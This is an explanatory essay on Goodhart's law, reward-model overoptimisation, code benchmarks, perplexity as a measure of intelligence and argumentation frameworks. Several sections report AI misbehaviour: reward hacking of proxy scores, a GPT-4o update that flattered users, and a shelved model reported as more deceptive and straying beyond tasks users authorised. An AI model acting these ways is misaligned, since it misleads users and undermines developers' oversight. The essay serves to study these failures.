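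### Goodhart's law

A measure can also fail when nobody has deliberately left anything out. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives the usual wording of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The British economist Charles Goodhart originally made the observation about monetary policy in 1975.

Suppose an editor uses a program to choose the best essay from a pile. The essays' true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 10. The program scores each essay exactly right, except that one in a thousand triggers a fault and gets 100 regardless of its quality. The editor prints the essay with the highest score.

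| Essays in the pile | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 |

The fault hardly ever matters with ten essays, but with 10,000 the winner is almost certainly faulty, and the editor might as well have drawn it at random. The program is equally accurate in every row, but a longer search is more likely to find its mistakes.

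If only worthless essays triggered the fault, the quality of the winner would fall towards zero. If the program had no such fault and was never wrong by more than half a point, the winner would keep getting better as the pile grew. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines such cases precisely. Harder optimisation drives the goal to its minimum in the strong form and leaves it short of its maximum in the weak form. In some cases, the proxy keeps working. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously*, the outcome depends mainly on how often the proxy makes very large errors compared with how often the goal takes extreme values. Even *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses ways AI could end in catastrophe, accepts that stronger optimisation doesn't always make a proxy harmful.

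*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) applies the idea to very capable machines, proving that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy reward will cause a catastrophe unless its designers specify the reward in astronomical detail. For agents of limited ability, a suitable proxy of modest length can still improve on the present situation. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law", and the editor with 100 essays is within the middle range of ability where such a proxy can help.

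This result supports Kakas's worry about superintelligence better than anything in his own paper, since it gives a reason why the danger should grow with ability. But it is about an agent that maximises one fixed reward, and superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, could take other forms.

### Reward models

Chatbot developers constantly face the editor's problem. They can't ask people to judge every answer during training, so they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. The chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

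In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when a system is optimised against a proxy for too long. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. As they optimised against the proxies, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept improving.

One of their methods was to write *n* answers and keep the one that the proxy liked best. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that the gold score, measured from its starting point, then follows a formula of the form

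*a*√*K* − *bK*,

where *a* and *b* are positive constants and *K* measures how far the selection has moved the chatbot's answers from what they were. *K* grows with the logarithm of *n*. The score is highest at *K* = (*a*/2*b*)² and is back where it started at four times that value. A developer who knew the constants could simply stop at the peak. In practice the gold score is what developers don't have, which is why Gao and colleagues had to invent one.

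The experiment is old and its judges were artificial, but later work has found the same pattern. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on people's choices between pairs of answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites experiments in which this method went wrong in the same way, sometimes before the model had seen all the training data once. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds the pattern across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on fresh human judgements slows the decline, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy would suggest, but each round helps less than the one before. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how much improvement a given number of human comparisons can support.

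This failure can occur even when the choice of criteria is balanced. Gao's proxies were trained to imitate the whole gold score, and they failed because they learned it imperfectly. A reward model that balanced efficacy, cognicacy and ethicacy exactly as Kakas wishes would have the same weakness if it had learned any of the three from examples. The common defences are to stop optimising early and to penalise answers that stray far from the original model's. Both limit how far the measure is optimised without changing the criteria.

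### The flattering update

One example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. For this update, it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. In OpenAI's early assessment, the new signal and some other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately.

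The checks before release didn't catch the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery, and the company decided to rely on the favourable results. It finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on the 27th, and began restoring the old version on the 28th.

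This case illustrates Kakas's point well. OpenAI had already written in its guidelines that the model should not flatter people, but nobody was measuring this at release. It also happened on a large scale. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, puts the number of weekly users at 500 million.

The case also fits his account badly in two ways. OpenAI was not pursuing a single dominant criterion, and the trouble came partly from adding a signal meant to reflect what users wanted. The company also reversed the update within days, then added tests for flattery to its release process and said that behavioural faults could block a release even when other measures looked good.

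### Code that passes its tests

The GPT-4o update is a single incident, but software allows a more systematic comparison. Automatic tests can show whether code works, but not whether anyone would want to maintain it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards in its *Research Update* (2025). It gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the projects' own tests 38 per cent of the time. METR then examined 15 of the proposed changes by hand and found none that a maintainer could have accepted as it stood.

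Four of the 15 changes had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR roughly estimated that a person would have needed 26 minutes on average to fix such a change, about a third of the time the original developer had spent on the whole task.

Of the changes that failed the automatic tests, 91 per cent had inadequate tests of their own and 89 per cent had poor documentation, about the same rates as among the changes that passed. One group had only four changes, so the evidence is weak, but the model doesn't seem to have sacrificed documentation to get working code. It was probably just worse at the things that automatic tests don't cover. METR suggests that training on automatically checkable rewards may be one reason, which is plausible, though the study wasn't designed to show it.

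In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 changes by AI models without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. That figure allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted. The models had one attempt each and could not respond to comments, so METR does not regard this rejection rate as a fundamental limit.

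The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, which the automatic tests don't measure, and this counts against pollution. The maintainers' acceptance rate did seem to be rising nearly ten percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence because the difference is smaller among the leading models alone.

The industry responded by measuring more things. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding company Cognition that grades whether a maintainer would accept the code. Besides correct behaviour, it covers damage to existing features, formatting, the quality of the tests the model writes, readability, and whether the model changed only what it had to. Open-source maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task.

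In one task, the model had to send every warning message through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 usually sent only the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. A user would see the same text on the screen, but if a developer later changed where the function sends its output, only the first line would go to the new destination. The maintainer considered this grounds for rejection, and most automatic tests would have missed it.

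In June 2026 that model scored 13.4 per cent on the hardest 50 tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter requirements in October. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5 per cent. About two weeks later Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent, the highest score in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

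These scores average the weighted marks that solutions earn for the requirements they meet, and the tasks differ from METR's, so 49.1 per cent isn't directly comparable with METR's acceptance rate of none out of 15. But a solution that misses any essential requirement gets zero, and the maximum is 100, so an average of 49.1 means that at least about half of the solutions met every essential requirement. In METR's sample from early 2025, every change had at least three of the five kinds of fault that the reviewers were looking for.

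### Work judged as a whole

A sceptic can answer that documentation and style improved because developers started to measure them, and that nobody knows what has happened to the criteria they still don't measure. This is a fair objection to any benchmark with fixed requirements, but it is weaker against tests in which people judge the finished work as a whole.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is such a test. It gives AI systems real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and product design, and human evaluators decide whether a client would find the result at least as good as a professional's. The best system at launch succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. DoNews reported in *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent by July 2026, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3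 per cent for Fable 5.2.

An evaluator can mark down a floor plan for a fault that no one thought to list, such as a bathroom that opens onto the kitchen. Results on this index rose sixteenfold in about a year. They should have stalled or fallen if developers had been raising benchmark scores by letting everything else get worse. The rise is the strongest evidence against the view that neglected criteria generally get worse as AI systems improve.

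Three projects in five still fall short, and an evaluator can judge only what is visible in the finished work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that the research group Epoch AI needed done. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two had the highest scores on its general index of AI capabilities.

Optimisation has a worse record on honesty and obedience, which are harder to see than the features of a floor plan. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the *Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to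 the tasks that users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

So OpenAI could still train a powerful model that had got worse in ways that mattered. But it found this out in tests before the release, and this time it gave the results more weight than the model's other attractions. In April 2025 it had gone ahead with a release despite its testers' unease. OpenAI now treats safety standards as a minimum requirement, at least some of the time, and such a requirement is one of the things that stop the clinic's program from doing harm.

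### Must accuracy cost understanding?

The discussion so far depends on the assumption that the criteria compete. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, denies this for one important pair, accuracy and ease of understanding. She argues that an accurate model doesn't have to be hard to understand, at least when each entry in the data has a clear meaning, such as a person's age or blood pressure. She calls the opposite view, which many people in the field hold, a myth.

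Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Its formula is secret. Rudin and her colleagues built a three-rule model that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from a Florida county. The model predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can immediately check these rules and dispute them, which is what Kakas wants from an explanation.

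She also argues more generally that, for many problems, a great many models are almost equally accurate. If this set of models is large and varied enough, it probably includes one that people can understand, and choosing that one sacrifices almost no accuracy. An understandable model may even end up more accurate, because people can spot its mistakes and correct the data.

Rudin's argument is much less convincing for text than for court records, and no one has found a three-rule replacement for a large language model. Where the argument does apply, many models are about equally accurate, and a developer who counts only accuracy will choose among them more or less by accident. Most of them may be unreadable, so the public can end up with a secret formula when an understandable one would have been about as accurate. To avoid this, somebody has to ask for an understandable model.

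### Law, tendency or correctable fault

Omitted criteria are certain to get worse, the effect called "pollution", only in a model like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, where the measure stays fixed, optimisation never stops and nothing protects those criteria. Outside such models, the evidence supports only a tendency for this to happen. Measures do become unreliable when systems are optimised for them, in much the same way across very different training methods, and there is good theoretical reason to expect more of this from more capable systems. But omitted criteria often improve anyway, because they help with the measured ones or because a better system is better at most things.

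The fault is easier to correct when people notice it soon and can undo it. OpenAI took three days to start withdrawing a flattering chatbot, but chemists took more than forty years to notice what the refrigerants could do to ozone. The 1987 agreement between governments to phase out the refrigerants has worked, but the gases stay in the air for decades and the ozone layer is still recovering. Kakas's word fits the refrigerants much better than the chatbot, because their harm accumulated. None of the studies of AI systems described here followed a neglected criterion long enough to show harm accumulating.

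His warning about human thought is more worrying than his general argument, because every remedy above relies on people to look at the results and object. Users who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o liked it, and their approval helped persuade OpenAI to release it. If an AI system gradually made its users less critical, they would rate it more highly, and the fault would have affected the people who are supposed to notice it. Researchers could look for this by testing, over several years, how well regular chatbot users find the errors in an argument without help.

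## Can one number say how intelligent a machine is?

Tests of coding or freelance work each measure one kind of ability. Superintelligence requires a broader measure, because any graph that shows machines overtaking people needs a number for intelligence on its vertical axis. If a sound number exists, Kakas has a stronger case that pursuing superintelligence means pursuing a maximum. One candidate is a mathematical definition that no computer can evaluate exactly, and another is a figure that AI companies routinely calculate for their own models.

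### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, went through the definitions of intelligence that psychologists and others had proposed. They settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they set out to make this precise, and arrived at the formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ).

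The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that answers each action with an observation and a reward. The rewards in one environment never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that simulates the environment. The weight 2^(−*K*(μ)) therefore halves with every extra bit.
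- Σ means that we add up the results for every environment a computer could simulate.
- Υ is the agent's intelligence.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and gets a reward for a correct guess. With fair coins it is best to say "one" every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess. The agent always wants reward, but the environment determines what earns it, so the formula covers countless different goals. (Within each environment it relies on the reward hypothesis.)

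The weights make simple environments count for more. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of their attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this justification. The justification is doubtful because Occam's razor is advice about what to believe. It doesn't imply that success in a simple environment shows more intelligence than success in a complicated one.

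### AIXI

Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score. He called it AIXI, from "AI" and the Greek letter ξ (xi). It starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with the weights above, and then repeats three steps:

1. It lowers the weight of environments that fit badly with what it has observed.
2. For each plan, it works out the average future reward over all the environments, according to their weights.
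3. It takes the first action of the best plan.

No finite computation can carry out these steps exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) says that building a practical test from even the score is not straightforward.

AIXI is probably the closest thing to a perfect intelligence that anyone has defined, and its optimality is established by proof, as Aristotle thought scientific knowledge should be. It would still do badly at many ordinary jobs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, and that many agents would beat it on Earth because they start with knowledge of our world.

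### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on its language, or more exactly on the *reference machine* that runs it. Suppose there are only two environments, a coin game and a maze. On one machine, the shortest program for the coin game is 3 bits long and the shortest for the maze is 6, and on another machine the lengths are reversed.

| Agent | Reward in coin game | Reward in maze | Υ, first machine | Υ, second machine |
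|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.114 | 0.027 |
| Q | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.027 | 0.114 |

Agent P is about four times as intelligent as agent Q when measured using the first machine and a quarter as intelligent when measured using the second, although neither agent has changed.

The choice of reference machine hardly matters for pure prediction. A different machine changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, so a predictor makes only a limited number of extra mistakes before the data corrects it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that no such guarantee exists for an agent that acts. An agent sees only the results of what it does, and a bad starting assumption may keep it from ever trying the action that would show the assumption is wrong.

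Leike and Hutter's main example starts with any computable rule of behaviour, such as "always turn left". They then choose a reference machine that gives a very high weight to a world that is normal as long as the agent turns left, but that gives no reward ever again once the agent turns right. They call that outcome hell. If this world has 99 per cent of the weight, the expected reward for turning right can't be more than about 0.01, even if every other world would give the maximum of 1. AIXI will keep turning left as long as it expects more reward than that from doing so. The two kinds of world look the same to an agent that only turns left, so AIXI never learns that turning right wouldn't have led to hell.

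An AIXI built on one machine can therefore score as close as you like to the minimum when its intelligence is measured with another. With a suitable choice of machine, any computable rule, including "always turn left", can score as close as you like to the maximum. Leike and Hutter also proved that every rule is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other agent, though it had counted as one of AIXI's merits.

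Nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are natural, so it is hard to dismiss these as contrived, although Leike and Hutter admit that one of theirs is unnatural. Legg and Hutter had avoided one common way of discounting future rewards because they didn't want "a range of definitions that vary according to a free parameter." The reference machine turned out to be such a parameter. AIXI is perfect only relative to the assumptions it starts with, though Leike and Hutter think it may still serve as a gold standard.

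### Predicting the next word

*Perplexity* measures how well a language model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We look up the probability that the model gave to each word before seeing it, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average the results. The average is the *log-perplexity*, also called the loss. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity. With some invented probabilities:

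| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "really" after "I" | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| "like" after "I really" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "chocolate" after "I really like" | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Log-perplexity | 1.54 | 1.23 |
| Perplexity | 4.6 | 3.4 |

Model 1 is about as uncertain as someone guessing among 4.6 equally likely words each time. Lower is better.

A good predictor is also a good compressor. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that an ideal code needs −log₂ *p* bits for a message of probability *p*. The three words together have a probability of 1 in 100 under Model 1, so they need about 6.6 bits, and 1 in 40 under Model 2, so they need about 5.3. Perplexity therefore has something in common with universal intelligence, which also depends on short descriptions, but anyone with a model and some text can compute perplexity.

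In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that perplexity is the key to understanding progress in AI. He thinks a model's intelligence comes from one simple process, the first stage of training, called pretraining, in which developers train a predictor on a huge body of text. From outside, the field seems to use a separate technique for each ability, but in his view most of these techniques only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. He wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and to use it in shared safety standards.

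OpenAI published its own figures with the essay. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI tested on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 to under 0.8 (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). This small-sounding drop means that the typical probability a model gives to the correct next piece of text (the geometric mean) rose from about 37 to 45 per cent. Over the same period, the models went from fluent conversation to expert cybersecurity and new results on open problems in mathematics.

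Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the fall became seven times as fast after February 2026, from about 0.022 a year to 0.156 a year.

### What the score misses

The same data show that OpenAI's models hardly improved at prediction between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that nearly all the company's progress in those years came from later stages of training. Anyone who tracked only perplexity would have missed the arrival of models that reason at length before they answer.

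The score is also hard to compare between companies, because models divide text into different pieces. One model might treat "chocolate" as a single piece and give it a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.30. Another might split the word into "choc", with a probability of 0.1, and "olate", with a probability of 1 once "choc" has appeared. Its average loss is (2.30 + 0)/2 = 1.15, half the first model's, even though both models give the whole word the same probability. Measuring the loss per letter corrects for this, provided that everyone uses the same text.

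Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden acceleration may be an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data. Another worry is that recent models train on more code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested publicly downloadable models on web pages, code and a mixture of other text. The choice of text made little difference to the results, which is some evidence against this worry.

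Perplexity has an advantage over computing power, which people often use as a rough measure of how advanced a model is. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computation, which lowers the loss without changing the number of operations. Anthropic recently disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

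### A limit on superintelligence

Eight days after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a use for the number in *People must remain in control of the future*. They begin with the belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and keep people in control. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before it passed each threshold. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

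Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". The first threshold in OpenAI's proposal would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The proposal doesn't specify where that threshold should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen if one didn't. Downes (2026), in a short comment with the same title as the essay, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, because a limit that rises only when safeguards are ready would constrain a laboratory until then, provided someone else decided when they were ready.

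The words "relative to people" raise a further difficulty, because measuring how far a machine exceeds people requires a scale that includes people, and perplexity ranks them oddly low. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had volunteers guess the next piece of ordinary text and found them consistently worse at it than even small language models. By this measure, machines were superhuman years before they could complete a day of human work. Perplexity can track how models change, but it can't measure how much more intelligent a model is than a person. Altman and Brockman would need some other comparison to measure that gap, and they say that society has to decide how large it should be.

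### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who helped discover the scaling laws for this loss in 2020, answered on 4 December. In Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he welcomes OpenAI's openness and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it would make a poor basis for a limit.

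Loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to solve problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. Faisal gives Kaplan's figures for some of OpenAI's models. The index in the last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
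|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The top three models have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of that gap came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet differ less, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly equal losses. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually shows the least it can do, but not the most.

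Ivanov also thinks the measure is easy to game. Under this limit, companies would want to look worse, the opposite of why they usually cheat on benchmarks. His extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, yet it could be brilliant at everything else. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They might train smaller models and optimise them harder. This is an example of Goodhart's law, since laboratories would shift their effort to whatever the limit doesn't measure. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. The same could happen during other kinds of pause, including Anthropic's decision in late November to delay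 the pretraining of its next model by six weeks.

Ivanov's study suggests how much a limit on perplexity might slow progress. It fits a straight-line formula to 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting a model's score on the Epoch index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 per cent of the progress would have continued (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). If the result carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because companies would put more work into reinforcement learning in response.

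Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the laboratories would check the figures. Pachocki had also asked for "perplexity and other measurements". Neither thinks one number is enough to decide when it is safe to continue, so they disagree less than the headlines suggest.

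### What benchmark scores have in common

The Epoch index can combine many tests because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Psychologists noticed the same thing in people more than a century ago and named the common element *g*, for general intelligence. To look for it, a statistician asks how much of the variation in all the scores a single underlying quantity could account for. If eight tests all correlated with one another at 0.77, for example, the answer would be

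(1 + 7 × 0.77)/8,

or 80 per cent. If they didn't correlate at all, it would be one-eighth.

Language models show a strong factor of this kind. In 2023 David Ilić analysed the scores of 1,232 models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another, and found that a single factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variance. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto got a similar result with different models and tests. Their strongest factor accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance, and the first three together for about 97 per cent. The second and third mainly reflected reasoning and programming.

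These figures are impressive partly because the leaderboards mix tiny models with models many times their size. Similarly, in a group of children aged five to fifteen, one factor will explain most of the variation in height, vocabulary and running speed, because older children are taller, know more words and run faster. Among ten-year-olds alone, a large vocabulary is a very weak predictor of running speed. The leaderboard factor separates weak models from strong ones well, but it may explain much less of the difference between the best few.

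A common factor also summarises only what the tests cover, which in these studies was mostly knowledge, reasoning and code. It doesn't measure whether a model is honest, follows its instructions or explains itself clearly. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults that a capability index isn't designed to show.

### Strange intelligence

Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, doubt that any single scale can adequately measure machine intelligence. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) builds on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes today's chatbots as "savant" systems that far exceed people in some ways and fall short in others, such as counting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this pattern strange intelligence, as opposed to the familiar intelligence of a typical human. They expect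 AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within the same field.

Their main argument is that the score depends on how the tasks are weighted. One person could list every kind of mental task, decide how much each one matters and combine a system's results into a score of 3.56. Someone else could draw up an equally reasonable list with different weights and get a very different score. Leaving out the tasks that humans happen to care about doesn't help, since there is no neutral list either. People can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and we would do badly if a dolphin judged us by its own tasks.

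They argue that a high IQ score doesn't show that a machine has broad abilities, because the link between IQ tests and other abilities was found in humans. They also argue that a ridiculous mistake doesn't show that a machine is stupid, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't show that people lack general intelligence. In one kind of mistake, a program mislabels a photograph that researchers have altered too slightly for people to notice. Later experiments suggested that such programs respond consistently to real patterns that people can't see.

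Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that every scale involves arbitrary choices, and Leike and Hutter proved something similar for the most general scale proposed. How much the choices matter depends on how strongly the tests correlate. Suppose one person builds an index from four of the eight tests and another person builds one from the other four. If all the tests correlate at 0.77, the two indexes correlate at 0.93 and will mostly rank models the same way. If the tests correlate at only 0.2, the indexes correlate at 0.5 and will often rank models differently. So an arbitrary index can work well for comparing language models with one another, but it is much less useful for comparing a model with a person, because abilities that go together in models may not go together in people.

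Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will keep some advantages for as long as our minds are built differently from machines, which would make a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense unlikely. This doesn't follow, because a different design is only a reason to expect a different pattern of strengths. The machine may still be above the human level in every ability, as the lopsided program A was in the hospital example.

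### Does an index imply a goal?

Bostrom's definition compares machines with people domain by domain, so it doesn't need a universal scale. It does need some agreement about what counts as a domain, because "virtually all" means little if one person counts board games as a single domain and another counts each game separately. Without that agreement the definition is vague, but it still doesn't make superintelligence the maximum of some quantity, which Kakas's argument would require.

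A useful index doesn't imply a single goal either. Doctors take a patient's temperature without trying to make it as high as possible. Altman and Brockman want to use perplexity as a ceiling rather than a target, and the Epoch index summarises the results of work developers did for many purposes.

Pretraining is the hard case because the index is itself the goal. Developers train the model to make one number, its error in predicting text, as small as they can. Kakas would expect a narrow result, but the models acquired a wide range of abilities that nobody had specified. This is probably because human writing contains arithmetic, gossip, law and chess, and a program can't predict all of it well without picking up something of each. Training a model to improve one number can produce many abilities if the task it measures is varied enough.

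Kakas's criticism does apply to qualities the number doesn't measure. A model gets the same credit for predicting a swindler's next word as for predicting a doctor's, so a lower loss doesn't make it more honest. Developers try to teach honesty in the later stages of training, using several rewards, and Kaplan complains that a limit on loss would leave those stages unmeasured. If governments or laboratories adopt an official number, they will have to monitor the unmeasured qualities most closely.

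## How would an AI built on argument and counter-argument reason?

Kakas would have a machine accept a conclusion when it can build a coherent case for it and defend that case against objections, rather than rank everything on one scale. Aristotle's pupils did something similar in their debates. Researchers in computational argumentation have since turned the idea into mathematics that a program can follow.

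### Arguments that defend themselves

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published the definition on which most of this field builds. An *argumentation framework* consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. Nothing in the definition depends on what the arguments are about. A set of arguments is *admissible*, meaning that it can defend itself, if it meets two conditions:

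- No argument in the set attacks itself or another member.
- Whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member of the set attacks it back.

Kakas, in *Argumentation* (2022), gives the example of a story in which Mary is very busy at the office when her phone rings. The reader wonders whether she wants to answer it. One argument, General, is that people normally want to answer their phones. Another, Busy, is that busy people normally don't. When the caller turns out to be Mary's mother, the reader can add a third argument, Mother, that people normally want to talk to their mothers.

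Two arguments with opposite conclusions attack each other if they are equally strong. Otherwise, only the stronger one attacks. Kakas assumes that the word "very" makes Busy stronger than General.

| What the reader learns | Attacks | Does Mary want to answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Mary is very busy and the phone rings | Busy attacks General | No |
| The caller is her mother | Busy attacks General; Busy and Mother attack each other | Perhaps |
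| Her mother is ill in hospital | Busy attacks General; Mother attacks Busy | Yes |

At the second stage, Busy can defend itself alone. General and Mother can also defend themselves together, because Mother attacks Busy, the only argument that attacks either of them. Both answers are then *plausible*. A conclusion is *definite* if a set that defends itself supports it and no such set supports the opposite, as happens at the first and last stages. (Specialists call the two kinds of conclusion credulous and sceptical.)

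### Acceptability

Kakas uses a somewhat more generous test than Dung's, which he calls acceptability. It is recursive, which means that the definition refers back to itself. We start by granting nothing. A set of arguments is acceptable, given what we have granted so far, in either of two cases:

- We have already granted all of it.
- Every attack on it meets a counter-attack that is itself acceptable once we also grant the set and the attack. No attack may come from the set itself or from what we granted earlier.

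A program can apply this test by drawing a tree, with the position at the top, the attacks on it below, the defences below those, and so on. The defender wins a line of the debate when the attacker has no reply, or when the defence can reuse an argument from higher up the line. The attacker wins in the corresponding cases, and the position is defeated if the defender loses even one line.

For example, suppose a speaker in ancient Greece proposes war on Thebes and answers an objection by saying that their city could use Thebes as an ally. An opponent can use the speaker's own proposal against this defence, since nobody can rely on an ally while making war on it. If the speaker has no other defence, the proposal fails. Kakas sees a close resemblance to the debates in the *Topics*, where the questioner also wins by getting the defender to contradict himself.

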